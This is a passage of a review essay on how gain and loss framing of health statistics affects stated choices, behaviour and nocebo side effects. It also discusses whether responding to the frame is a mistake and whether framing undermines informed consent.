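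This judgement rests partly on ruling out other explanations. Wall and colleagues asked people to list their thoughts about two programmes, but nobody in these experiments was asked to do the same for a surgeon's survival rate. The affect heuristic can't be ruled out either, because Kube and Riecke found that the frame changed how concerned people were but didn't test whether the extra concern changed a later decision.

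No single theory explains how framing affects risky choice. Query theory has the best experimental support because the framing effect shrank when researchers changed the theory's proposed cause, but a good part of the effect remained. Gist could explain some of the rest, and Wall and colleagues accept that the two theories are compatible, since a gist such as "some will die" might determine which arguments come to mind first. Kühberger describes a 2023 study in which Huizenga and colleagues compared formal models of four explanations and found that most people's choices fitted a mixture.

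Researchers also disagree about whether the two kinds of framing need separate explanations. *Extending decision making competence to special populations* follows Levin's classification and attributes them to different mechanisms, which agrees with the finding that people's responses to one kind don't predict their responses to another. Kühberger suggests instead that risky-choice framing may be a special case of attribute framing, in which the wording makes the sure option look better or worse and the choice follows. Peters and Levin's results only partly support this idea. Their more numerate students chose almost entirely in line with their ratings of the separate options, but among the less numerate, the frame also had a large effect on choice that the ratings didn't explain.

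Medical choices such as the lung cancer problem are even harder to explain. Each version describes both treatments with the same word, "alive" or "dead", so association alone gives no reason to prefer either treatment. Fuzzy-trace theory seems to do better. In the death figures, some patients die during surgery and none during radiation, which favours radiation. In the survival figures, the contrast is only between most patients surviving and all of them surviving. But Macchi and Zulato's revised death figures kept the contrast between some deaths and none, and most readers still chose surgery.

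## Does the frame change what patients choose and what they go on to experience?

In the lung cancer experiment, the frame changed what people said they would choose. Patients facing a real decision may choose differently, and the wording might affect which symptoms they notice afterwards. Researchers have tested both possibilities, though far more often with imaginary or dummy treatments than with real ones.

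### What people say they would choose

Ancker and colleagues reviewed experiments on single health probabilities. They found that people were more willing to accept a treatment when a gain frame described its benefit, such as "90% of patients survive", and less willing when a loss frame described its harm, such as "10% of people have side effects". They graded the evidence for both effects as strong.

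Each grade rests on a few findings, and the grade for benefits rests on three. In one study by Levin and colleagues and another by Garcia-Retamero and Cokely, a gain frame made people more likely to choose the option. In the third, by Bigman and colleagues, the framing of a vaccine's success rate changed how likely people thought the vaccine was to work, but not their intention to have it. The reviewers' own criteria require findings to agree for a strong grade, so these three should earn a moderate one.

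The vaccine result also shows why perceived probability is a poor guide to what people decide. A better impression of the success rate affects only one of the things they may consider, which also include how likely they are to catch the disease, how bad it would be and what their doctor advises.

The findings on harms are more consistent. In all four studies that Ancker and colleagues name, a loss frame reduced people's intention to accept the treatment. In one of them, a 2000 article by Gurm and Litaker, notation could account for part of the effect. Its title compares "99% safe" with "a risk of 1 in 100", which differ in notation as well as frame, and the review contains moderate evidence that people are more likely to act on a chance written as "1 in 20" than as "5%".

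The reviewers have one finding on actual behaviour, from Garcia-Retamero and Cokely, who found a similar effect of framing on what people reported doing. The reviewers grade this as insufficient evidence. Ancker and colleagues say that studies of health numbers have mostly measured immediate responses and seldom followed people long enough to see what they did.

### A larger review that found little effect

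Cochrane's reviewers came to a different conclusion. They searched for trials of attribute and goal framing up to October 2007 and pooled 35 studies, with 51 comparisons and 16,342 people. They also looked for trials with health professionals and policy makers, but all the participants were members of the public.

| Kind of framing | Outcome | Studies | Standardised difference (95% confidence interval) |
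|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Understanding | 1 | −0.58 (−0.94 to −0.22) |
| Attribute | Perceived effectiveness | 2 | 0.36 (−0.13 to 0.85) |
| Attribute | Persuasiveness | 11 | 0.07 (−0.23 to 0.37) |
| Attribute | Behaviour | 1 | 0.09 (−0.14 to 0.31) |
| Goal | Perceived effectiveness, screening messages | 5 | −0.30 (−0.49 to −0.10) |
| Goal | Persuasiveness, treatment messages | 3 | −0.50 (−1.04 to 0.04) |
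| Goal | Behaviour | 16 | −0.06 (−0.15 to 0.03) |

Positive numbers favour the gain frame and negative numbers favour the loss frame. The reviewers conclude that both kinds of framing "may have little if any consistent effect" on people's health behaviour.

Ancker and colleagues' strong grades concern intention, while Cochrane's conclusion concerns behaviour, which explains much of the apparent conflict between them. Each review has only one study of behaviour after attribute framing, so neither provides much evidence on it.

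The reviews also cover different messages. Sixteen of the studies in the Cochrane review measured behaviour after goal-framed messages, which do not have to contain a number. Ancker and colleagues included only experiments that presented health numbers. A weak effect of "you will live longer if you have this test" on attendance is therefore poor evidence of how patients respond to a survival rate.

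The two reviews come closest to disagreeing about persuasiveness. Across Cochrane's eleven studies of attribute framing, the average gain-frame advantage is only 0.07. The interval around that average is wide for so many studies, which suggests that their results differed a good deal. It runs from a loss-frame advantage of 0.23 to a gain-frame advantage of 0.37, which would matter in a clinic.

Pooling studies could hide real effects if their numbers described different things. "90% of patients have no side effects" and "90% of unvaccinated people stay free of influenza" are both gain frames, but the first makes a drug more attractive and the second makes a vaccine seem less necessary. Their average effect could be close to zero even if both changed people's decisions. Ancker and colleagues reduce this problem by treating benefits and harms separately. Cochrane's reviewers couldn't explain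 the differences between the studies they reviewed, and suggest that framing may work only under conditions that researchers have yet to identify.

The reviews' results also depend on how they combined the evidence. Cochrane averaged effects from every eligible trial, including many of low quality, whereas Ancker and colleagues graded how well the credible findings agreed, regardless of effect size. Together, the reviews suggest that when a number describes the treatment itself, its frame often changes what people say they would choose, but no one has shown that it changes what they do.

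For goal framing, Cochrane's figures on behaviour are more informative, because sixteen studies give a narrow interval. The end of that interval most favourable to loss frames is a difference of 0.15. If 50 in 100 people acted after a gain-framed message, about 57 in 100 would then act after a loss-framed one.

### Messages about cancer

A later meta-analysis found an effect on behaviour but not on intention. *Effects of Message Framing on Cancer Prevention and Detection Behaviors* (Ainiwaer, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pooled 24 randomised trials, published between 2000 and 2020, in which people without cancer read either a gain-framed or a loss-framed message about a particular cancer. Some messages encouraged prevention, and others encouraged detection, such as through screening.

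Many researchers had expected the best frame to depend on the type of behaviour. They reasoned that gain frames should suit prevention, which offers a fairly safe and certain benefit, and that loss frames should suit detection, because a test can bring bad news. Earlier meta-analyses gave this idea mixed support. Ainiwaer and colleagues cite work by O'Keefe and Jensen in which gain frames had an advantage for disease prevention, but not for skin cancer. For detection, pooled results showed no significant difference between frames, except for breast cancer.

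In the 24 trials, the frame had almost no effect on intentions or attitudes. For intentions, the standardised difference was −0.05 for prevention (−0.19 to 0.09) and 0.02 for detection (−0.26 to 0.29). In the 84-country experiment on pandemic messages, loss frames also left intentions almost unchanged, though they raised anxiety.

In the six trials that recorded behaviour, more people took up a detection behaviour after a loss-framed message than after a gain-framed one. The odds after a gain-framed message were 0.76 times the odds after a loss-framed one (0.64 to 0.90). If 50 in 100 people had a test after reading the loss frame, about 43 in 100 would after reading the gain frame. The advantage of loss framing was weaker in trials that measured behaviour after more than six months.

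Psychologists usually treat intention as the step before action, so it is odd for a message to change what people do without changing what they intend. However, the two results come from different sets of trials, and six is a small number of trials. Ainiwaer and colleagues also left out unpublished studies, and journals are more likely to publish a trial that found an effect. An odds ratio of 0.76 converts to a difference of about 0.15 on the scale that Cochrane used, which is at the edge of Cochrane's interval. The two meta-analyses are therefore compatible with each other and with a small advantage for loss-framed messages about screening.

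### Resuscitating an infant born at 23 weeks

Framing matters most when a family must decide quickly and can't reverse the decision. An infant born at 23 weeks of pregnancy, about 17 weeks early, usually dies without intensive care and often dies even with it. Parents and doctors may choose intensive care, in which machines support the infant's breathing and heart, or comfort care, in which staff keep the infant warm and comfortable until it dies.

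In *Message framing and perinatal decisions* (2008), Haward, Murphy and Lorenz studied how framing affects the decision whether to resuscitate an infant. According to the summary by Desmond, Brubaker and Ellner in *Decision-making strategies* (2013), some participants read the infant's chances of surviving and of having no disability, while others read the chances of dying and of being disabled. Those who read the gain frame were more likely to choose resuscitation.

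Gong, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *How to Best Convey Information About Intensive/Comfort Care to the Family Members*, adapted the scenario in China and published their exact wording. They had planned to recruit pregnant women and their relatives, but the local ethics committee asked for a preliminary study with other people. They therefore recruited patients in a Beijing neurology department and their relatives, 572 of whom completed the study. They randomly assigned each person to one of two descriptions:

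- Gain frame: with intensive care, 25 of 100 infants will survive, and 15 of those 25 will not have severe developmental disabilities. With comfort care, no infants will survive.
- Loss frame: with intensive care, 75 of 100 infants will die, and 10 of those who do not die will have severe developmental disabilities. With comfort care, all the infants will die.

Everyone answered four times. They first read a brief account of the birth and the two kinds of care, and chose on the basis of figures per 100 infants and then per 77,000. They then read a much more detailed account and answered both questions again. These are the percentages who chose intensive care:

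| Account of the care | Figures | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Per 100 infants | 94.7% | 90.7% |
| Brief | Per 77,000 infants | 94.6% | 87.7% |
| Detailed | Per 100 infants | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| Detailed | Per 77,000 infants | 83.7% | 77.6% |

More people chose intensive care in the gain frame every time, but the difference was significant only for the second question. Nearly everyone preferred intensive care after the brief account, so there was little room for the frame to affect choices.

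The figures for that second question also contain an error. In the gain frame, 19,250 of 77,000 infants survive and 11,550 of them have no severe disability, which leaves 7,700 with severe disability. The loss frame gives 770. This may be only a misprint in the article, but participants may equally have read the wrong figure. If they did, the loss frame understated the number of severely disabled survivors tenfold, which should have made intensive care look better. Yet fewer people chose it in that frame, so the error may have hidden part of the framing effect.

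The amount of detail mattered more than the frame. After the fuller account, support for intensive care fell by 9 to 13 percentage points in both frames. Everyone read the accounts in the same order, though, so some may have changed their minds simply because they had thought about the question for longer.

Gong and colleagues then sorted participants by their four answers. About 85% consistently preferred intensive care, 7% consistently preferred comfort care, and 8% began with intensive care and switched after reading the details. The odds of consistently preferring comfort care over intensive care were 2.6 times as high in the loss frame (1.2 to 5.6), 3.9 times as high among people with low numeracy, and 8.9 times as high among people who disagreed that preserving life is important. The frame changed some people's choices, but most answers followed from what people already valued.

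Fuzzy-trace theory offers a plausible explanation for the direction of the effect. In the gain frame, the gist is that some infants survive with intensive care and none survive with comfort care. In the loss frame, the gist is that most infants die with intensive care and all die with comfort care, which sounds like a smaller difference.

None of these participants was expecting a premature baby. *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents: The COPE Randomized Clinical Trial* studied people much closer to the situation, the parents of very preterm infants. Each parent watched two scripted videos about a serious complication, one framed optimistically and one pessimistically, and 89.1% preferred the optimistic one. The trial did not measure which treatment they would choose. But if the result of Haward, Murphy and Lorenz holds for real parents, a doctor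 who speaks in the way most parents prefer will also nudge some of them towards intensive care.

### How a warning can cause a symptom

A frame could affect patients even if it didn't change their choices, because expecting a symptom can help cause it. This is the nocebo effect, the unpleasant counterpart of the placebo effect. A person warned that a tablet can cause headaches may get one even if the tablet is a dummy.

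Barnes, Faasse and colleagues (2019), in *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?*, suggest how this could happen. The warning makes people expect the symptom and worry about it. Worry makes them pay more attention to their bodies, so they notice sensations they would otherwise have ignored. They may also blame the tablet for a headache they would have had anyway.

Doctors can't leave the warning out, because patients need to know about side effects before they agree to a treatment. They can, however, frame it differently. "90% of people do not get a headache" contains the same information as "10% of people get a headache", but may make patients expect headaches less and so prevent some of them.

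A good test needs three groups: one that reads the loss frame, one that reads the gain frame, and one that gets no warning or no treatment. The third group shows how many people would have had headaches anyway. If the loss-frame group has no more headaches than the third group, the warning has produced no nocebo effect for the gain frame to prevent.

### The influenza vaccine trial

The earliest trial of whether framing affects patients' choices and experiences is also the closest to ordinary medicine. In *Framing effects on expectations, decisions, and side effects experienced*, O'Connor and colleagues (1996) randomly assigned 292 patients with chronic lung or heart disease, who had not previously had an influenza vaccination, to gain-framed or loss-framed information about the vaccine. The gain frame gave the percentages of people who stay free of influenza with and without the vaccine,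 and the percentages who have no side effects (for example, 60% will not get a sore arm). The loss frame gave the percentages who catch influenza and who have side effects (40% will get a sore arm). Patients received the information in speech, writing and pictures.

The patients then decided whether to have the vaccine. Vaccination rates were similar in both groups, and so were scores for decisional conflict, meaning how torn people felt about the choice. Evidence from real medical decisions like this one is rare. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that the frame had no effect because these patients knew influenza was dangerous for them and wanted to follow medical advice.

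The two parts of the message may also have had opposite effects on vaccination. A gain frame for side effects makes a vaccine more acceptable, but a gain frame for influenza makes the disease seem less threatening. A trial that framed only the side effects might have found a different vaccination rate.

Three days after vaccination, the researchers telephoned the patients to ask about symptoms and days off work. Those given the gain frame reported fewer whole-body side effects, such as muscle aches and chills, and missed less work. Barnes and colleagues put the reduction at about 17 to 19% for muscle aches and chills and 8% for absence from work.

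The gain frame also brought patients' expectations closer to the stated risks of side effects, though both groups overestimated them. At least for this vaccine, this counts against the worry that a gain frame makes patients think a treatment is safer than it is.

Only patients who chose the vaccine could report its side effects, so the comparison leaves out everyone who refused. The two groups had similar vaccination rates, which makes a serious imbalance less likely. The trial had no group without a warning, so it can't show how many of the aches came from expectation rather than the vaccine.

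### Experiments since the vaccine trial

By 2019, Barnes and colleagues had found only six experiments on whether positive wording reduces side effects. Four used attribute framing, and the vaccine trial was the only one of the six with patients. The table shows the largest effect that Barnes and colleagues report for each of the four, converted to d.

| Treatment | People in gain and loss frames | Advantage of gain frame (d) |
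|---|---|---|
| Influenza vaccine | 148 and 144 | 0.39 |
| Dummy capsule, presented as an anxiety drug | 36 and 39 | 0.49 |
| Dummy tablet, presented as a well-known medicine | 102 and 101 | 0.22 |
| Sham brain stimulation | 48 and 51 | 0.18 (not significant) |

The capsule experiment has the best design of the four because it included an untreated group. Faasse and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of Side Effect Information Framing on Nocebo Effects*, told volunteers that the study was about benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, and described four possible side effects. Both the gain-frame and loss-frame groups reported more of these symptoms than the untreated group, so the warnings produced a nocebo effect. The gain-frame group reported fewer symptoms than the loss-frame group during the session, but the difference had disappeared by the next day.

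The gain frame did not significantly lower people's expectations of side effects in that experiment, although lower expectations are supposed to be how it reduces symptoms. It did lower them in the vaccine trial. Faasse and colleagues had fewer than 40 people per frame and could easily have missed a modest change, so their experiment doesn't settle how framing reduces symptoms.

Webster and colleagues gave volunteers in London a dummy tablet after they had read one of two leaflets. Of those who read the gain-framed leaflet, 32% blamed at least one symptom on the tablet, compared with 47% of those who read the standard leaflet. Among people who reported any symptom, the number and severity of symptoms were about the same in both groups. But the leaflets also differed in their verbal labels and number formats, so the experiment can't show how much of the 15-point difference came from the frame.

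In the brain stimulation experiment, the researchers warned people that a headache was 70% likely or, in the gain frame, 30% unlikely. Headaches were more common among people who were warned than among those who were not, but did not differ significantly between the two frames. People get little comfort from a gain frame when the good outcome is the less likely one.

In the other two experiments that Barnes and colleagues reviewed, researchers told volunteers that dizziness from a heart drug, or any side effect from a painkiller, was a sign that the medicine was working. The message about the heart drug had no effect on how often dizziness occurred or how strong it was. With the painkiller, people reported more side effects but found them less intense. These messages added a claim about the drug instead of only changing the frame, so the results provide little evidence about gain and loss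 frames.

Newer studies have not made the answer much clearer. In *Using Positive Attribute Framing to Attenuate Nocebo Side Effects*, Mao, Barnes and colleagues (2021) compared a gain frame with a loss frame, a general warning and no warning in 99 volunteers using virtual reality, which can cause a form of motion sickness. Kube and colleagues cite the study as evidence that gain frames lead to fewer side effects, but they describe a later experiment on headaches by Helfer and colleagues as less clear.

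*Comparing the effects of message framing and nocebo education on psychological outcomes* (Spotts, Coleman and Geers, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 210 people received information about a treatment for COVID-19. The gain frame lowered their expectations of side effects. A video explaining the nocebo effect changed different outcomes, so the two methods might complement each other. Nobody took the treatment, so the experiment could not show whether the gain frame would also reduce the side effects people experience.

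Some reviewers draw broader conclusions than these experiments support. *The “Are You OK?” Paradox*, a 2026 review of negative suggestion in health care, links negatively framed risk information, long lists of side effects and an emphasis on harm to more reports of symptoms, especially vague ones. The last two change how much patients are told as well as how it is worded.

Whether patients hear a warning at all may well affect them more than how it is worded. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, a 2026 systematic review, includes a study in which telling men with enlarged prostates about sexual side effects led to more reports of reduced semen. In another, people with chronic back pain who heard a stronger warning before acupuncture did not report significantly more side effects.

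All these experiments depend on what people report. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, also from 2026, points out that people can attribute fewer symptoms to a dummy tablet for different reasons. They may have fewer headaches, or they may have the same headaches but stop blaming the tablet or stop mentioning them. A doctor would welcome fewer headaches, but could miss a real side effect that needs attention if patients stop mentioning their symptoms.

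### The placebo cream

Kube and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the frame and the number format, which earlier experiments had often mixed. The first of the three studies in their 2026 article was the online experiment with four fictional medicines, in which loss frames made people expect a higher risk of side effects. The other two tested whether such expectations lead to symptoms.

In the second study, 199 people came to a university laboratory in Germany for what they believed was research on heat pain. The researchers measured how much heat each person could stand, then applied a cream to the forearm. They said it contained lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, but it was an ordinary cream with thyme oil. They also warned that the cream could cause itching, and randomly assigned each person to be told that itching occurs in 25% of people, occurs in 1 out of 4, does not occur in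 75%, or does not occur in 3 out of 4. Participants read the warning in the consent form and heard it again just before the cream went on. They rated any itching from 1 to 4 two minutes later and again after a second heat test.

The analysis covered the 179 people who had not rejected the story about the painkilling cream. Only 10.6% of them reported itching after the first wait and 11.7% after the second test, nearly all of it mild. Neither the frame nor the number format made a significant difference. The results were about eight times as likely if the frame had no effect on itching as if it had one (a Bayes factor of about 8).

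This is weaker evidence against a framing effect than it sounds, because so few people itched. Even if the loss frame had doubled the share of people with itching from 7% to 14%, an experiment with about 90 people per frame would have found a significant difference only about one time in three.

The wording had also done little to change people's expectations, which it needed to do before it could affect what they experienced. People who read "1 out of 4" put their chance of itching at 38% on average, compared with 28% to 30% for the other three wordings. The overall effect of the frame was not significant (d of about 0.27), whereas in the online study d had been 0.65 for a side effect with a 10% chance. Worry about side effects did not differ significantly either.

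People who expected itching reported slightly more of it, with a correlation of 0.28 at most. If a change in expectation affects symptoms no more strongly than that, a shift of 0.27 standard deviations in expectation would change itching by less than 0.08 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take nearly 3,000 people per frame.

In the third study, Kube and colleagues raised the stated chance of itching to 60% and added a group that heard nothing about itching, which the second study had lacked. Of the 110 people in the analysis, 37 heard that itching occurs in 60% of users, 37 heard that it occurs in 6 out of 10, and 36 were in the new group. The researchers dropped the gain frame, partly because it would have meant something different once itching was the more likely outcome.

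| What people heard about itching | Average expected chance of itching |
|---|---|
| Occurs in 60% of users | 51% |
| Occurs in 6 out of 10 users | 42% |
| Nothing | 25% |

The warnings considerably raised expectations of itching but did not increase symptoms. About 17% of participants reported itching shortly after the cream went on, with no significant difference among the three groups. The experiment therefore produced no nocebo effect, so the gain frame in the second study probably had none to reduce. People who received no warning still guessed a 25% chance of itching, almost as high as the 28% among readers of the gain frames in the second study. Asking about itching may have been enough to make people expect some.

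Kube and colleagues think that itching was the wrong symptom to choose. Creams usually soothe the skin, and lidocaine can relieve itching, so the warning may have contradicted what people felt or knew. Most earlier experiments that caused itching by suggestion had also used histamine, electricity or touch to produce a sensation. People who have no itch to begin with have nothing to misinterpret, and these participants were mainly thinking about how much heat they could bear.

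They suggest testing framing with active medicines instead. The clearest effect on patients still comes from the 1996 trial, perhaps because a vaccine that leaves many people with a sore arm or aching muscles gives them real sensations to interpret.

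## Is reacting to the frame a mistake, and does stating both sides prevent it?

Suppose a patient accepts an operation that 90 in 100 people survive, but would have refused it on hearing that 10 in 100 die. Tversky and Kahneman would call this an error. Both descriptions give the same facts, and the patient's best choice depends on the facts, so one of the two answers must be worse. This is the reasoning behind description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice.

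Kahneman and Tversky also appealed to people's own standards. Kahneman later wrote that the person choosing should judge whether the two versions differ enough to justify different choices. If people then want to be consistent and can't be, they have failed by a standard they accept. In 1984 the two psychologists reported that people who had answered both versions of the disease problem within a few minutes were typically puzzled by their conflicting answers. They wanted to give the same answer twice, but still felt drawn to the sure programme in one version and the gamble in the other.

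McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, point out that Kahneman and Tversky gave no figures for how many people want to answer both versions consistently. Frisch (1993) found that, among participants whose answers to the disease problem changed with the frame, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said afterwards that people should treat the two versions alike. Many of them did want to be consistent, but in the second experiment slightly more than half saw nothing wrong with their answers.

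McKenzie and colleagues then tested whether the arguments change people's minds. In one experiment, a doctor could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of people or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart showed participants that both statements describe the same result. Just over half still thought it was in the patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording. Reading an argument for responding the same way to both wordings, an argument against it or both made no significant difference.

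In another experiment, people rated how lean some ground beef was after reading that it was "85% lean" and again after reading that it was "15% fat". The two ratings differed for 45% of them. When the researchers put the descriptions side by side and explained that only the wording differed, 15% of all participants changed a rating, mostly to make the two match. After reading arguments on both sides, only 2% changed a rating. People who had shown a framing effect rated giving different answers to the two descriptions as slightly reasonable (6.4 on a scale with a midpoint of 6), while the others rated it as unreasonable (3.3).

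These results weaken the claim that people violate their own standards. But people who have just given two different ratings have a motive to call the difference reasonable, so their opinions aren't independent evidence about whether the principle is right.

### When no option is best

The argument that reacting to the frame is a mistake also assumes that one option is best for each patient. Standard theory bases this on an assumption called completeness, which says that a person comparing any two options either prefers one or values them exactly equally. McKenzie and colleagues think rational people often have no such ranking. Someone may value a hat at $10 to $20 without having an exact price at which it stops being worth buying.

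The lung cancer problem shows how this could apply to patients. Out of every 100 patients, surgery leaves 12 more alive than radiation after five years, but radiation leaves 10 more alive at the end of treatment. Leaving aside the one-year figures, a patient who counts a five-year survivor twice as heavily as an early one should choose surgery (24 against 10), and one who counts a five-year survivor half as heavily should choose radiation (6 against 10). Many patients may know only that their weighting lies somewhere between the two. Their values then don't determine which treatment they should choose, so neither choice is a mistake, even if the wording decided it.

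McKenzie and colleagues accept that two choices that are harmless on their own can leave a person worse off together, as in the pair of money bets where most people picked a combination that was $10 worse than another available one, whatever happened. They doubt that such pairs are common outside the laboratory. Their argument shows only that an outsider can't say a choice swayed by wording is wrong, so it gives a patient no reason to let the wording decide.

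### Hearing "200" as "at least 200"

Other critics argue that the two versions do not mean the same thing to readers. The psychologist David Mandel suggested in 2014 that people hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die". The gamble is not ambiguous in this way because its description covers everyone.

If that is how people read the disease problem, the usual answers make sense. Someone who thinks the sure programme will save 200 or more might expect about 250 survivors, and so should choose it over the gamble, which saves 200 on average. Someone who thinks 400 or more will die under the sure programme might expect about 450 deaths, and so should choose the gamble, which averages 400.

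Yeo, in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, describes the two main tests. When Mandel asked 147 people how they had understood the numbers, 64% said they had read an incompletely described outcome as a minimum and 30% as an exact figure. Only the first group showed the usual framing effect. In an experiment with 228 people, Mandel removed the ambiguity by adding "at least" or "exactly" to the sure option. With "at least", 67.7% of people chose in line with the usual framing pattern, and with "exactly", the framing effect disappeared.

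Other researchers have not been able to repeat this result. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson reported on the research blog Data Colada that the framing effect remained when the word "exactly" was added. Chick and colleagues also questioned Mandel's direct evidence, because people who have already chosen may report whichever reading makes their choice look sensible. McKenzie and colleagues add that framing also affects bets about money, where people seem unlikely to read a stated sum as a minimum.

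Researchers can also remove the ambiguity by describing the sure option in full. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, the 2026 replication in which the framing effect survived this change, Michael DeKay gave 1,697 American adults four problems about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. These are the percentages of choices that went to the gamble:

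| Wording | Gain frame | Loss frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (sure option half described) | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Both options fully described | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |

Fully describing the sure option removed more than half of the effect, so leaving out half of the description matters. Ambiguity about the total can't explain the ten points that remained. Earlier experiments had usually found no effect with full descriptions, but in most of them fewer than 100 people read those descriptions, so they could have missed an effect of this size.

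DeKay thinks the remaining framing effect comes from the negative phrasing. The full gain version adds that 400 people "will not be saved", which sounds less grim than "no people will be saved" in the gamble. The full loss version adds that 200 people "will not die", which sounds less cheerful than "no people will die". A model that gave these phrases less weight left no significant framing effect unexplained, but a model based on the "at least" reading left a significant one. DeKay devised the better model after registering the study's plan, but it also fitted the data from an earlier experiment.

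None of these experiments asked people to judge a survival rate for an operation. Yeo argues that people probably read "at least" into those rates too, and that this would distort death rates more than survival rates. A patient who hears "90 in 100 survive" as a minimum can imagine 90 to 100 survivors, while one who hears "10 in 100 die" as a minimum can imagine 10 to 100 deaths. If each patient thought every number in the range equally likely, the first would expect 95 survivors and the second 45.

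That is the extreme case, as Yeo says, because most people who hear "10 in 100" surely expect a number near 10. Context also affects the reading. When Mandel attributed the choice to scarce medical resources, most people took the number saved as a maximum. A doctor who reports a count, such as "of the last 100 patients, 90 survived", probably leaves less room for either reading.

### What listeners learn from the choice of frame

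A patient who takes "90 in 100" to mean exactly 90 can still have a good reason to respond to the frame, because the speaker's choice of frame can be informative. McKenzie and colleagues call two statements logically equivalent if each follows from the other, as survival and death rates do. They call them informationally equivalent only if the listener learns nothing else relevant to the decision from which one the speaker chose. Survival and death rates often aren't informationally equivalent, because speakers don't choose between them at random.

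McKenzie and Nelson showed in 2003 that listeners infer what came before from a speaker's choice of frame. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, and participants told that someone had described a glass this way tended to infer that it had been full. In a medical version, people who read that a new treatment had a 50% survival rate were more likely than those who read that it had a 50% mortality rate to infer that the old treatment was worse.

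Sher and McKenzie (2006) checked that people make the same connection when they don't know what the experiment is about. They gave participants a full cup and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other, then put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the edge of the table. Both cups ended up half full. Those asked for the half-empty cup were more likely to pick the one that had started full.

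A frame can also show what the speaker thinks. Sher and McKenzie described a research team as either impressive or unimpressive and asked people to report its record to a manager. People were more likely to report the number of successes when the team was described as impressive. A manager who prefers a team with "30 successes out of 50" to one with "20 failures out of 50" may therefore be responding to an implied recommendation.

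Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a patient could learn in this way. Suppose that half of new treatments are better than the usual one. Suppose also that doctors say "90% survive", instead of "10% die", about 80% of the better treatments and 50% of the others. Before the doctor speaks, the patient should put the chance that this treatment is better than usual at 0.5. After hearing the survival rate, the chance is

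(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.62

After hearing the death rate instead, it is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 0.29

The patient should then think better of the treatment after hearing the survival rate, because the doctor's choice of frame is evidence about the treatment. The size of the effect depends on how often doctors choose each wording for better and worse treatments. Nobody has measured this, and the percentages in this example are invented.

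Leong and colleagues (2017) tested whether such inferences cause framing effects, using a basketball player who "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60%". People valued the player more in the first frame. A second group read one of the frames and guessed how well a typical player shoots, and those who read "made" guessed lower. A third group saw both figures for this player, along with a guess from someone in the second group. They valued the player more when the guess came from someone who had read "made", so the inference was enough to produce the effect without a one-sided frame.

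In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball, and so already knew what a typical player scores, showed a much smaller framing effect. The same people reacted as strongly as everyone else to whether a medical treatment was described by its survival rate or its death rate, so they were not resistant to framing in general.

This defence fails whenever the wording doesn't depend on the quality of the treatment. If a hospital's consent form gives the survival rate for every operation, patients will read "90% survive" whether the treatment is good or bad. The chance that the treatment is better than usual stays at 0.5, and a patient who feels encouraged by the wording has made a mistake. The same is true if a doctor always mentions survival to reassure people. Patients usually can't tell whether the wording depends on the treatment's quality. If they thought there was an even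 chance that it came from a form, the survival rate should raise their estimate that the treatment is better than usual only to about 0.55.

Patients also learn little from the frame when they already know the usual survival rate, as the basketball experts knew the usual score. And the information in a frame can't easily explain choices between two treatments that are both described by survival rates or both by death rates, as McKenzie and colleagues point out about the disease problem. Someone would have to show that speakers use the gain frame for both programmes when the sure one is better, and nobody has yet shown this. McKenzie and colleagues' defence is therefore strongest for a doctor describing one treatment in conversation, and weak for leaflets and for the lung cancer problem.

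### Does framing undermine consent?

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before most treatment, and valid consent makes it permissible for them to go ahead. Jason Hanna argued in 2011 that framing creates a puzzle for this idea. A patient might agree to surgery after hearing the survival rate but would have refused after hearing the death rate. Both descriptions are accurate and relevant, so there are equally good grounds for thinking that the patient has given permission and that the patient has not. Hanna concludes that such a patient's consent can't settle whether the doctor may operate, and that we may have to reconsider how much consent matters.

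Luke Gelinas replied in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* (2015) that a tendency to switch between equivalent frames doesn't by itself make consent invalid. He allowed that the wording might still matter if patients understand death rates less well than survival rates and the doctor knows it, because a death rate alone may then not be an adequate description.

In *Consent's Been Framed*, Chwang treats framing as the same kind of problem as ignorance. Someone can validly buy a bicycle without knowing the risk of injury, but most ethicists think a patient can't validly agree to surgery without knowing its risks. Chwang gives two reasons for the difference. Medical decisions usually have higher stakes, and doctors know far more than patients can be expected to find out. Both reasons apply to framing too, so Chwang thinks a patient's consent should be free of framing effects as well as informed.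 Doctors can achieve this by explaining the effect to patients or removing it some other way.

Director, in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, argues that consent still counts when framing has influenced it. People agree to things for trivial reasons all the time, and their agreement is still valid. If a customer orders the salad but would have ordered the steak had the waiter mentioned it, the waiter should still bring the salad. Competent adults are entitled to be inconsistent, and Director thinks overriding their decisions for that reason would be paternalistic. Director also argues that a doctor can't avoid framing, because any description uses some words, and so should choose the words that lead the patient towards the option that best fits what the patient wants. Shlomo Cohen had earlier defended a similar use of framing to benefit patients.

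Yeo thinks one-sided framing is usually wrong because it misleads. If a majority of patients hear "10 die" as "at least 10 die", a doctor who says only that has given them a false idea of one of the most important facts about the treatment. Yeo would allow one-sided framing only if it prevents great harm or greatly strengthens the patient's autonomy, works reasonably well, and has no equally effective alternative that doesn't mislead, such as openly arguing for the treatment.

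Director answers that framing by definition can't deceive, because the two statements are logically equivalent. This is the weakest part of the argument. A listener can draw a false conclusion from a true statement, and the experiments on glasses and basketball players show that people draw different conclusions from equivalent statements. A doctor who says "90% survive" about a treatment that is worse than usual, knowing that patients will take the phrase as a good sign, has misled them even though the number is correct.

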